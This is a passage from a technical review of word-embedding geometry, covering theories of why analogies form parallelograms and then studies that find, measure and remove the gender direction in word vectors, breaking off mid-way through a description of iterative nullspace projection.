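Most of the criticism concerns the assumption that word vectors point in all directions equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments by Mimno and Thompson (2017), who found that skip-gram vectors generally do not. Korchinski and colleagues add that perfect evenness would give the PMI table d equal eigenvalues, while those of real text vary widely. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object that the model uses the same vector for a word as a target and as a context. A PMI table built that way cannot have negative eigenvalues, but the tables of typical texts do.

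Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid modelling how text comes about. They look for a statistic of two words that determines the distance between their vectors, since opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths. They call it co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y).

The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the table exactly, that each context vector is a scaled copy of the corresponding word vector, and that every word has the same probability of occurring near another instance of itself. Under these assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as csPMI rises. An exact analogy then requires csPMI to be the same for king–queen as for man–woman, and the same for king–man as for queen–woman.

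A four-sided shape with equal sides is not always a parallelogram. Folding a square sheet of paper along its diagonal, for example, keeps its four sides equal, but opposite sides are no longer parallel. Allen and Hospedales raised this objection to an early version of the theorem. The current version also requires the four points to lie in one plane.

The evidence for the theorem is moderate. For random word pairs in Wikipedia, squared distance correlated with negative csPMI at 0.50. Across the 14 relations of the Google set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between word pairs (correlation −0.70). The extremes were the capitals of common countries (variance 0.35, accuracy 95%) and currencies (variance 4.0, accuracy 9%). But a country and its currency typically occur together only 19 times in Wikipedia, against more than 3,400 times for a common country and its capital. Embeddings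 fit rare pairs less accurately, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the accuracy gap is due to variance and how much to rarity.

Allen and Hospedales start from paraphrase, an idea they take from Gittens and colleagues (2017), whose derivation needed all words to be equally frequent. The word "king" paraphrases the pair "man" and "royal" if the words around "king" have the same probabilities as the words around places where "man" and "royal" both occur. For the analogy, the pair queen and man has to paraphrase the pair king and woman. That is, every context word c must be as likely near queen and man together as near king and woman together. If the two words of each pair occur independently, both in the text as a whole and near any given c, then

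log P(c | queen, man) = log P(c) + PMI(queen, c) + PMI(man, c),

and the same holds for king and woman. Setting the two equal gives

PMI(queen, c) + PMI(man, c) = PMI(king, c) + PMI(woman, c)

for every c, which is the parallelogram.

Real words are not independent, so Allen and Hospedales include exact error terms in their proof. One measures how far the paraphrase fails, and others measure the dependence between the words in each pair. The dependence terms of the two pairs have opposite signs, so they cancel if king and woman depend on each other in the same way as queen and man. The log k term from word2vec also cancels.

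The proof applies to the full PMI table, in which each word has one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary. Allen and Hospedales assume but do not prove that word2vec roughly preserves these sums when it compresses the table. They illustrate the error terms for king and queen on a small corpus, where the total error was smaller for queen than for the other words. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that this is not systematic evidence that the required paraphrases occur in text, and *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* rejects the paraphrase account. The account is difficult to check directly because that requires counting how often three words occur together, and most such combinations are rare.

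### Words as lists of attributes

The conditions in these theories concern particular sets of four words. Korchinski and colleagues instead propose a general property of vocabulary that would make the ratios equal for many sets at once. They want it to account for four observations:

- The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in the table of co-occurrence ratios already separate words by meaning.
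- Accuracy on analogies rises as an embedding keeps more eigenvectors, and then levels off.
- Analogies work better when the embedding approximates the logarithm of the ratio.
- Analogies survive the removal of every word pair that exemplifies the relation, such as king–queen and man–woman.

The last observation comes from an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2020), and it poses a problem for the csPMI theorem. If king and queen never occur together, their csPMI is undefined because it contains the logarithm of zero, but the analogy still works.

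Korchinski and colleagues model each word as a list of d attributes, each +1 or −1, with one word for every combination. Each attribute influences the surrounding words independently of the others. In the simplest version, the co-occurrence ratio of two words is the product of one factor per attribute. The factor for attribute k is 1 + s_k if the words agree on it and 1 − s_k if they differ, where the strength s_k lies between 0 and 1. The four-word example is this model with two attributes, of strengths 0.56 and 0.35. A fuller version allows one value of an attribute to be rarer than the other.

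Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁α₁α₁′ + γ₂α₂α₂′ + … + γ_dα_dα_d′,

where α and α′ are the attributes of the two words and γ_k = ½ log [(1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k)]. Apart from the constant, the table contains one pattern per attribute and nothing else. A word's vector has the coordinate √γ_k · α_k for each attribute, so changing one attribute adds the same vector to every word. Analogies are exact for any set of strengths, as long as the embedding has room for all the attributes.

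Without the logarithm, the ratio expands into many more patterns. With eight attributes there are 8 patterns for single attributes, 28 for products of two, and 256 in all. In the simplest version, an attribute's eigenvalue is proportional to its strength, and a product's eigenvalue is proportional to the product of its attributes' strengths. A product is therefore always weaker than any attribute in it, which is why the top eigenvectors separate words by meaning, but it can be stronger than an attribute outside it. If three attributes have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two has strength 0.72. An embedding that adds patterns in order of size includes this product long before the weak attribute, which causes the same problem as the r·f coordinate in the four-word example.

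Simulations with eight attributes matched the derivation. With the logarithm, accuracy reached 100% once there were as many dimensions as attributes. With the plain ratio and widely varying strengths, accuracy was generally below 100% and fell as added dimensions introduced more products.

Korchinski and colleagues then built embeddings of increasing dimension from the Wikipedia co-occurrence counts of 10,000 words and tested them on the Google analogy questions. Accuracy began to rise at low dimension, at different points for different relations. Embeddings built from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio did better than those built from the plain ratio, and their accuracy levelled off at high dimension. The model predicts that the plain ratio does badly only if the table's eigenvalues vary widely, and those of the real table did. The model matches the shape of the accuracy curves but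 not their height, since without noise it predicts perfect analogies and real embeddings fall well short of that.

#### Noise, missing words and deleted pairs

A real vocabulary does not contain a word for every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. The model tolerates both because each attribute affects every entry of the table. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, n, while random noise with standard deviation σ in each entry produces eigenvalues of at most about 2σ√n. For 4,096 words and σ = 1, that limit is about 128, while an attribute with γ = 0.36 has an eigenvalue of about 1,475. The noise does harm only when an embedding has so many dimensions that many of them capture noise. In one simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues added mild noise and kept only 15% of the words, which removes over 97% of the table. Accuracy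 was still excellent with 12 or more dimensions.

The same reasoning explains why deleting word pairs has little effect. Removing the gender pairs from a table of 4,096 words deletes only one entry from each paired word's row, such as the entry for queen in king's row or the entry for woman in man's. King's row still contains the entries for actor, actress, husband and wife, which also depend on gender. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the matching pairs from the Wikipedia table, one relation at a time, accuracy hardly changed.

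This is the strongest reason to prefer the attribute model to the csPMI theorem. Under the attribute model, the gender direction comes from how often masculine and feminine words co-occur with words across the whole vocabulary, and sentences that mention a king and a queen together contribute almost nothing to it.

The model is still a drastic simplification. Most words are neither masculine nor feminine, although Korchinski and colleagues show that allowing a third, neutral value changes the main patterns only slightly. They note that the model also leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses the same tools to study hierarchies. It assumes that the co-occurrence of two words depends on how far apart they are in a tree of categories. It finds that,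 in real text, the average co-occurrence statistic is positive for words close together in the tree and falls quickly towards zero with distance.

Independence is a stronger assumption than either of these. The model predicts parallel differences for any attribute that affects context in the same way regardless of the word's other attributes, but it does not predict which relations meet this condition. Many relations score low on the balanced test set of Gladkova and colleagues, and testing whether a failure of independence explains this would require measuring the counts for each relation.

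### The order in which directions appear

An embedding program starts from small random vectors and adjusts them step by step, rather than computing eigenvectors. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this process by replacing word2vec's training objective with a degree-four polynomial that approximates it when the vectors are short. Training with the polynomial went much as it does with the original objective, and the resulting vectors did about as well on later tasks. The polynomial objective can also be solved exactly, which gives the vectors at any moment of training from the text statistics and training settings alone.

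According to this solution, the model learns one group of directions at a time, each orthogonal to the earlier ones, until it has used all its dimensions. Karkada and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia, each of the leading groups represented a recognisable topic. Directions for more abstract concepts, which can complete analogies, emerge during training.

Such an order is easiest to explain in a simpler case, where training reduces the squared error of a factorised table. The strength a of a pattern with eigenvalue λ then grows at a rate proportional to a(λ − a). While a is tiny, it grows exponentially, and faster for larger λ. It stops growing when it reaches λ. In the PMI table of the four-word example, the eigenvalue is 2.56 for royalty and 1.44 for gender, so from a very small start the gender direction takes nearly twice as long to appear. Until then, king and queen have almost the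 same vector, as they would in an embedding with too few dimensions.

The order also depends on the training objective. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified model that predicts the next token. With ordinary squared error, the model first learned the concepts that contribute most to the table, but with a suitably weighted squared error it learned all the concepts simultaneously. Real language models train on cross-entropy, for which the same exact solution is not available.

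### From word counts to deep networks

These derivations cover models that give each word a single vector and compare vectors only by inner products. What such a model learns depends only on how often words appear near each other and a few settings. The derivations don't describe the nonlinear layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They also concern only parallel differences, so they cannot show whether later computation depends on the direction.

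Korchinski and colleagues see the structure of word embeddings as a precursor of similar structure in large language models, and suggest that the statistics of language are fundamental to both. This is plausible, because a language model learns from the same text and must capture its statistics to predict it well. But how a transformer is trained seems to matter more than we would expect from the theory of word counts.

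*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on synthetic facts about entities in different categories. The models first fitted the facts they had seen, then learned to combine facts, and only later solved analogies between categories. This last ability emerged after the vectors of entities in different categories had become geometrically aligned, and the study reports signs of the same mechanism in pretrained language models. Whether the ability emerged depended heavily on the data and on training settings such as weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Larger models were not consistently better at solving analogies. In the attribute model, by contrast, an analogy that the counts support always appears once the embedding has enough dimensions.

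## Observation: the gender direction in Google News vectors

Each analogy question depends on a single pair of words, such as man and woman. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) combined several pairs to find one direction for gender. They compared it with people's judgements and then removed it from most of the vocabulary.

Their motive was practical, because many programs used word vectors and could pick up stereotypes from them. For example, a search engine might use the vectors to find pages about computer science students. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, the engine would rank John's page higher, because the vectors for computing terms are closer to those for male names.

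The vectors came from a public 300-dimensional word2vec embedding of 3 million words and phrases, trained on Google News articles. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1. Of the 50,000 most frequent entries, they kept the 26,377 that had fewer than 20 characters and contained only lower-case letters.

### From ten pairs to one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues write that "gender pair differences are not parallel in practice" and give three reasons. Different pairs carry different stereotypes, many words have more than one meaning (a law "grandfathers" an old practice, and sailors "man" a ship), and word counts from any finite text are noisy.

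They therefore used ten pairs. To check that each pair reflected what people mean by gender, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to list words that are gendered by definition (such as waitress) and words that are gendered by stereotype (such as sewing). They kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers suggested most often for each list. They then used each pair to classify these words, labeling a word female if its vector was closer to the vector of the pair's female word. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

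| Pair | Correct, by definition | Correct, by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Every pair classified most words correctly. The pairs were nearly as accurate on stereotypes as on definitions, so a direction built from them will contain both.

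Bolukbasi and colleagues combined the pairs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Let d₁ to d₁₀ be the ten differences, each scaled to length 1. The first principal component is the unit vector g with the highest value of

(1/10) × [(d₁ · g)² + (d₂ · g)² + … + (d₁₀ · g)²].

This value is the share of the variance that g explains. Because all the vectors have length 1, it is also the average squared cosine between the differences and g. It would be 100% if all the differences were parallel.

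Principal component analysis usually starts by subtracting the mean of all the vectors. Subtracting the mean of the differences would be a mistake here, because that mean is roughly the shared direction the method is meant to find. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead subtract each pair's midpoint from its two words, which leaves half the difference and its negative. *VERB* (2021), a work on visualising such methods, also notes that the differences need no further centring.

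The first component explained most of the variance, and far more than any other component. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same analysis on 1,000 sets of ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, and the average shares declined gradually from one component to the next. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost orthogonal, so each component explains roughly a tenth of the variance (between about 7% and 14%, by a standard result on random matrices). The gender pairs therefore share a direction that chance would not produce.

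Differences can share a direction in this sense and still have wide angles between them. Suppose there are three differences, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The squares of their components along the first axis are 1, 0.64 and 0.64, so that axis explains 76% of the variance, but the last two differences are 74 degrees apart.

How much variance the first component explains depends on the word pairs. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, used a different set and found that the first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. The leading direction is still dominant in their results, but about half of the variance lies outside it.

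First names give a similar direction. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, trained GloVe on Wikipedia, averaged the vectors of ten common women's names, and subtracted the average for ten common men's names. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.809 with the first principal component of their gendered word pairs, or an angle of 36 degrees. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06 in magnitude. This is good evidence that the gender direction does not depend on a few pronouns and family words, although an angle of 36 degrees is too large to treat the two directions as the same.

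### Comparing the direction with people's judgements

To test whether the geometry matched stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the names of occupations onto she − he. They used only this pair for this test because both words are frequent and have few other meanings. They excluded words such as businesswoman, whose spelling indicates gender. The occupations at the female end included homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those at the male end included maestro, skipper and philosopher.

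Ten workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between the projections and the ratings was 0.51. This measure compares the order of the items rather than their values, and is 1 when the two orders are identical. At 0.51, the projections match the general tendency of the ratings but often differ from them on particular occupations.

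The projections were more consistent between embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated them with GloVe vectors trained on a large collection of web pages, and the two sets of projections had a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is not peculiar to Google News or word2vec. But both methods fit similar co-occurrence statistics, so their agreement mainly shows that the pattern is common in English text.

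The vector for "nurse" is closer to the female words than the male ones, even though "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Writers tend to mention a nurse's gender when it is unexpected, so simple counts of word pairs would not reveal the association. The vector's position fits the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, in which a word's place along the gender direction depends on how it co-occurs with words across the whole vocabulary.

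Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a program generate analogies. A standard analogy question supplies three words, but theirs supplied only she and he, and the program searched for pairs x and y such that she is to x as he is to y. It scored each pair by

cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise.

The score is high when the two differences are close to parallel. The threshold δ keeps x and y related in meaning. They set it to 1, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between vectors of length 1. Without the threshold, the rule compares only direction, as Levy and Goldberg did, and for most words paired with "he", the best partner on the "she" side is "her".

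Ten workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring analogies. Seventy-two analogies, such as queen–king and waitress–waiter, were accepted as appropriate by at least five workers. The paper counts 29 as stereotypical, among them sewing–carpentry, nurse–surgeon and softball–baseball. It gives the threshold for this count as five workers too, but the ratings in its appendix yield 38 analogies at that threshold and 29 at a threshold of six.

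### Measuring direct and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish words that are gendered by definition, such as sister, from words that ought to be neutral, such as nurse. They define the direct bias of an embedding as the average size of the neutral words' components along g:

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c,

where the sum runs over the set N of neutral words and |N| is their number. The absolute value stops male and female leanings from cancelling. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1 it is the average absolute cosine, and as c approaches 0 even the slightest leaning counts almost as much as a strong one.

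For 327 occupations, DirectBias with c = 1, which is the average absolute cosine with g, was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this to confirm that many occupations have a substantial component along g, but they give no baseline. Random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046, so the occupations score less than twice as high. This is only a rough baseline, because word vectors are not spread evenly in all directions. The order of the occupations along the direction is better evidence of stereotypes than the average size of their components.

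Gender can also affect the similarity of two neutral words. Receptionist is much closer to softball than to football, possibly because both receptionist and softball are associated with women. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias. To measure it, they remove the component along g from both words, rescale the vectors to length 1, and calculate how much of the similarity has gone. If w⊥ and v⊥ are the vectors without their gender components, then

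β(w, v) = [w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w·v).

For example, suppose w·g = 0.6, v·g = 0.5 and w·v = 0.5. The gender components contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the similarity, so w⊥·v⊥ = 0.2. The lengths of w⊥ and v⊥ are √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 and √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.866. After rescaling, the similarity is 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.866) ≈ 0.289, and β = (0.5 − 0.289) / 0.5, or about 42%. Without rescaling, β would be 60%.

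Bolukbasi and colleagues applied β to the occupations at the two ends of the direction softball − football. Gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between receptionist and softball, 35% for waitress and 20% for bookkeeper. The figure was −1% for pitcher, meaning that removing gender made it slightly more similar to softball. Gender accounted for 2% of the similarity between footballer and football. These differences make sense because pitchers play softball, while receptionists have no particular connection with it.

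However, β is a ratio, so it can be large even when two words have little similarity. If their similarity is only 0.1 and each has a component of 0.2 along g, β is 38%, although removing gender lowers the similarity by less than 0.04. The measure also counts only the words' components along g as gender.

### Neutralise, equalise and soften

The first step in the debiasing method is to decide which words should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched a dictionary for definitions that contain words such as female, man or sister, and selected 218 words by hand that are gendered by definition. They then trained a linear classifier on this list and applied it to the rest of the 3 million entries, producing 6,449 gendered words. They treated all other words as neutral.

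Neutralising removes the component along g from the vector of every neutral word, such as "nurse", and rescales the result to length 1.

After neutralising, nurse can still be more similar to one of he and she than to the other, because those two words also differ in other directions. In the original vectors, babysit is much closer to grandmother than to grandfather. Equalising replaces the parts of two paired words that lie outside the gender direction with their average, then places the words at equal distances on either side of zero along g. In two dimensions, with g as the first axis, suppose that female is (0.6, 0.8) and male is (0.28, 0.96). Their second coordinates average 0.88, and a vector of length 1 with that second coordinate has a first coordinate of ±√(1 − 0.88²), or about ±0.475. Female therefore becomes (0.475, 0.88) and male becomes (−0.475, 0.88). Every neutralised word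 has 0 as its first coordinate, so it is equally similar to both.

Both words in this example start with a positive component along g, as they do in the Google News vectors. If the method rescaled these components without centring them first, the two words would get the same vector.

Equalising also deletes differences that have nothing to do with bias. A language model ought to find "grandfather a regulation" more likely than "grandmother a regulation", but it can't if the two vectors differ only in gender. The softer alternative looks for one linear transformation T of the whole space that minimises

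‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖².

The columns of W are the vectors of all the words, the columns of N are the vectors of the neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The first term penalises changes in the inner products between words. The second penalises any component that neutral words still have along the gender direction. The weight λ, which Bolukbasi and colleagues set to 0.2, balances the two terms. When λ is very large, the neutral words lose their gender component completely, as they do in neutralising.

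The program then generated a new list of 150 analogies from the neutralised and equalised ("hard" debiased) vectors. Workers judged 6% of them stereotypical, down from 19%, while the number of appropriate analogies stayed similar. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the answer changed from nurse to physician. Softening removed fewer stereotypes. Scores on two standard word-similarity benchmarks and one standard analogy benchmark barely changed.

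| Vectors | Similarity (RG) | Similarity (WS) | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

The method almost guarantees the fall from 19% to 6%, so the fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Equalising makes she − he point exactly along g, and the difference between two neutralised words has no component along g, so such a pair scores zero and cannot appear on the new list. The nine stereotypical analogies that remained, such as hostess–bartender and maid–housekeeper, each contain one of the 218 words that the method treats as gendered by definition. Later experiments found plenty of gender information in other directions, which a test that measures bias along g can't detect.

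The benchmark scores are more informative because they show that similarity and grammar in this embedding hardly depend on the neutral words' components along g. However, removing one of 300 dimensions was unlikely to do much damage.

### How the search rule shaped the analogies

The analogy in the paper's title, with homemaker as the answer for woman, became a standard example of bias in AI. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, showed that this answer depends on how the program searches. The usual sum rule, which produced it, does not allow words from the question as answers. When Nissim and colleagues removed this restriction, the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" was computer programmer. The sum rule's answer for doctor also changed, from gynecologist to doctor. The researchers object that it is unfair to call a program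 biased for not returning an answer it was not allowed to give.

The rule that generated the 150 analogies has a related problem. It can't pair a word with itself, because the difference between the two vectors would be zero and have no direction. Its results also depend on δ and on the size of the vocabulary. Nissim and colleagues varied both for the query "man is to doctor as woman is to what?"

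| Most frequent words included | δ = 0.8 | δ = 1.0 | δ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 500,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the 50,000 most frequent words and δ = 1. "Gynecologist" ranks 51,839th, so their cut-off only just excluded it. "Gynecologist" is also not obviously a stereotyped answer, since it might reflect the gender of the doctor's patients rather than the doctor's own. It is hard to say what an unbiased embedding should return for a question with no agreed correct answer.

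Nissim and colleagues also criticise how researchers choose and report such questions. Their main example is a study of racial stereotypes by Manzini and colleagues. In its first version, Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed the questions but still reported answers that seemed to confirm the stereotypes, which they had picked from further down the list of results.

This last criticism applies less to the 150 analogies, because the program chose them from a single pair of words and workers judged all of them. But the count of 29 holds only for one threshold and one vocabulary, so it does not measure how biased the embedding is overall. Even with the full vocabulary and no ban, the direction-based rule still gave the stereotyped answers "nurse" for "he is to doctor as she is to what?" and "schoolteacher" for the question about computer programmers.

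The results that involve no search are unaffected, because they use neither a ban nor a threshold. They are the first principal component, the order of occupations along she − he, and that order's correlations with people's ratings (0.51) and between embeddings (0.81). Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases and reject only analogies as a way of measuring them.

### The word association test

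*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) also measured stereotypes in word vectors, but without using analogies or principal components. It adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Most people are faster when flowers share a response with pleasant words, and insects with unpleasant ones, than when the pairing is reversed. The adapted version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), replaces reaction times with cosine similarities between word vectors.

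WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. For example, X and Y might be words for mathematics and the arts, and A and B male and female words. The association of a single word w is

s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B).

The effect size is the mean of s over X minus the mean of s over Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. The p-value is the fraction of other equal splits of the target words that give a larger difference in means than the original split.

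Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to public GloVe vectors, which Pennington and colleagues had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from the psychological studies, so they had little freedom to pick words that would give a striking result. All ten associations they tested appeared in the vectors, and the table gives seven.

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
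|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

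The two columns are not comparable in size, because one describes variation between people and the other variation between words. A small difference between the vectors can also produce a large effect size. Suppose that s is 0.10 and 0.12 for two mathematics words, and 0.02 and 0.04 for two arts words. The means differ by 0.08 and the standard deviation is about 0.041, so the effect size is 1.94, close to the maximum of 2, even though all four words lean towards the male side and the differences are small. *ML-EAT* (2024), which proposes a more detailed version of the test, notes that the original returns only one effect size and one p-value.

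Caliskan and colleagues remark that their approach does not require an algebraic formulation of bias. It is nevertheless closely related to directions. If we scale all the vectors to length 1 and write x̄, ȳ, ā and b̄ for the means of the four sets, the top half of the effect size is

(x̄ − ȳ) · (ā − b̄).

The WEAT statistic is the inner product of two differences, one between mathematics and arts words and the other between male and female words. WEAT therefore tests whether two concept directions are aligned rather than orthogonal. It does not test whether the word pairs that define a concept have parallel differences, because averaging a set of words gives a direction even when the words are widely scattered.

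The direction ā − b̄ can also differ from g. When Kresin and colleagues removed the first principal component from three embeddings, direct bias necessarily fell almost to zero, because that component defines it. The WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose as they removed more components.

Official statistics provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's idea of a stereotype. Across 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between a variant of s and the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women in 2015. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with 1990 census data was 0.84. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) extended the comparison to vectors from a century of American text and found that the vectors followed changes in stereotypes over time.

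The correlation of 0.90 is much higher than the 0.51 that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, but the two studies used different vectors, occupations and types of correlation, and compared the vectors with different things. The higher correlation still shows that a single weighted sum of a word's coordinates can recover a fact about the world quite accurately, which supports the claim that gender is linearly readable.

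### What a leading principal component shows and assumes

A dominant first component shows that the chosen differences lie near a common line, but not that they point the same way along it. The formula squares each component, so swapping the two words in half of the pairs would not change the result. The direction is more convincing if it also sorts words that were not used to find it, as she − he, which is close to g, did with occupations.

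The share of variance can even be higher for a worse choice of pairs. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) compared matched pairs with shuffled ones. The first component usually stood out more for the matched pairs, but in some cases it had a larger share for the shuffled pairs. In a collection of *New York Times* text, the directions from matched and shuffled gender pairs both picked out gendered words, but only the direction from the matched pairs separated male words from female ones.

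Principal component analysis also assumes that the concept of interest is the main thing the pairs have in common. If the male word in every pair were also the more frequent one, g would mix gender with frequency, and we couldn't detect this from the share of variance. Using names as well as family words and pronouns helps rule out some of these confounds, but not those that affect all three kinds of words.

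The leading component, like a cosine, also depends on the inner product, so stretching the space can change it even when a skip-gram model's predictions stay the same. For the earlier differences (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), the first axis explains 76% of the variance. If we triple the second coordinate of every word vector and rescale the new differences to length 1, the second axis explains 56% and becomes the leading component, even though one difference has no component along it and the other two have components of opposite sign. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the ordinary inner product, as does almost everyone who works with these vectors, and their direction is the leading one under that inner product.

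The variance outside the gender direction g might be noise, other meanings of particular words, or more information about gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues hypothesize that g captures the gender subspace, and their algorithms also work with several directions. Principal component analysis can't distinguish between these possibilities, but one can do so by removing g from the vectors and training a new classifier to predict gender from what remains.

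## Removal: how many directions a concept occupies

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that removing the gender direction g from the Google News vectors leaves stereotypically female and male words easy to tell apart, so g does not contain all the gender information in the vectors. Later methods use thousands of words, instead of ten pairs, to learn what to remove. Some must remove dozens of directions to hide gender from a linear classifier and others only one, but this difference depends on the methods rather than on gender.

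### What remains without the gender direction

Gonen and Goldberg tested two debiased embeddings. One was the Google News embedding after neutralising and equalising. The other was a version of GloVe by Zhao and colleagues (2018), whose training concentrates gender in the last coordinate of each vector so that users can drop that coordinate. Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest male or female by the component each word had along he − she before debiasing.

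| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of neighbours with former bias | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

For the clustering test, Gonen and Goldberg used a program to sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups without the labels. They trained the classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. For the correlations, they counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and compared the count with the word's component along he − she before removal. They also repeated three gender tests from WEAT with first names as the gendered words. All three associations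 remained statistically significant in both embeddings, though one only barely (p = 0.047).

These results make sense because neutralising hardly changes the distances between neutral words. If two occupations each have a component of 0.08 along g, the average that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, neutralising them reduces their inner product by only 0.0064. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

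The labels in these tests come from each word's original component along he − she, not from people's judgements. The tests therefore show that the rest of a word's vector predicts that component, at least for strongly gendered words. The classifier was also nonlinear, so its 88.9% accuracy doesn't show that the remaining information lies along other directions.

### A curved version of the gender subspace

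Bolukbasi and colleagues assumed that gender occupies a linear subspace, but the leftover information might mean they were wrong. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this assumption with kernel principal component analysis. This method maps each vector nonlinearly into a higher-dimensional space, for example by adding the squares and products of its coordinates, and finds the principal components there. Deleting a flat subspace of the larger space can amount to deleting a curved surface in the original one. Vargas and Cotterell tried several kernels, the functions that define the mapping.

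The nonlinear versions did no better. On Google News vectors, a classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's was 97.4% accurate before debiasing, 70.2% after the linear method, and 71.5% to 72.0% after three nonlinear ones. On GloVe vectors, it was 75.7% accurate after the linear method, about 75% after two of the nonlinear ones, and 91.4% after the third. Results were similar for WEAT scores and the neighbours of professions. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias, but add that some other nonlinear technique might work better.

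This conclusion is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's. Vargas and Cotterell compared a flat and a curved way of generalising from the same few word pairs, and found that curvature does not help. But both ways leave gender information behind, since an accuracy of 70.2% is still far above the 50% expected from guessing. (This figure isn't directly comparable with Gonen and Goldberg's 88.9%, which comes from a different set-up.) Neither method can find information that is missing from the pairs, so the gender subspace could be flat but have more directions than ten word pairs can show.

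### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from labelled words. Their goal was to make gender "linearly guarded", meaning that no linear classifier can predict it better than by always guessing the most common label. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
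2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of the classifier's weights, which is the set of all vectors to which the weights assign zero.
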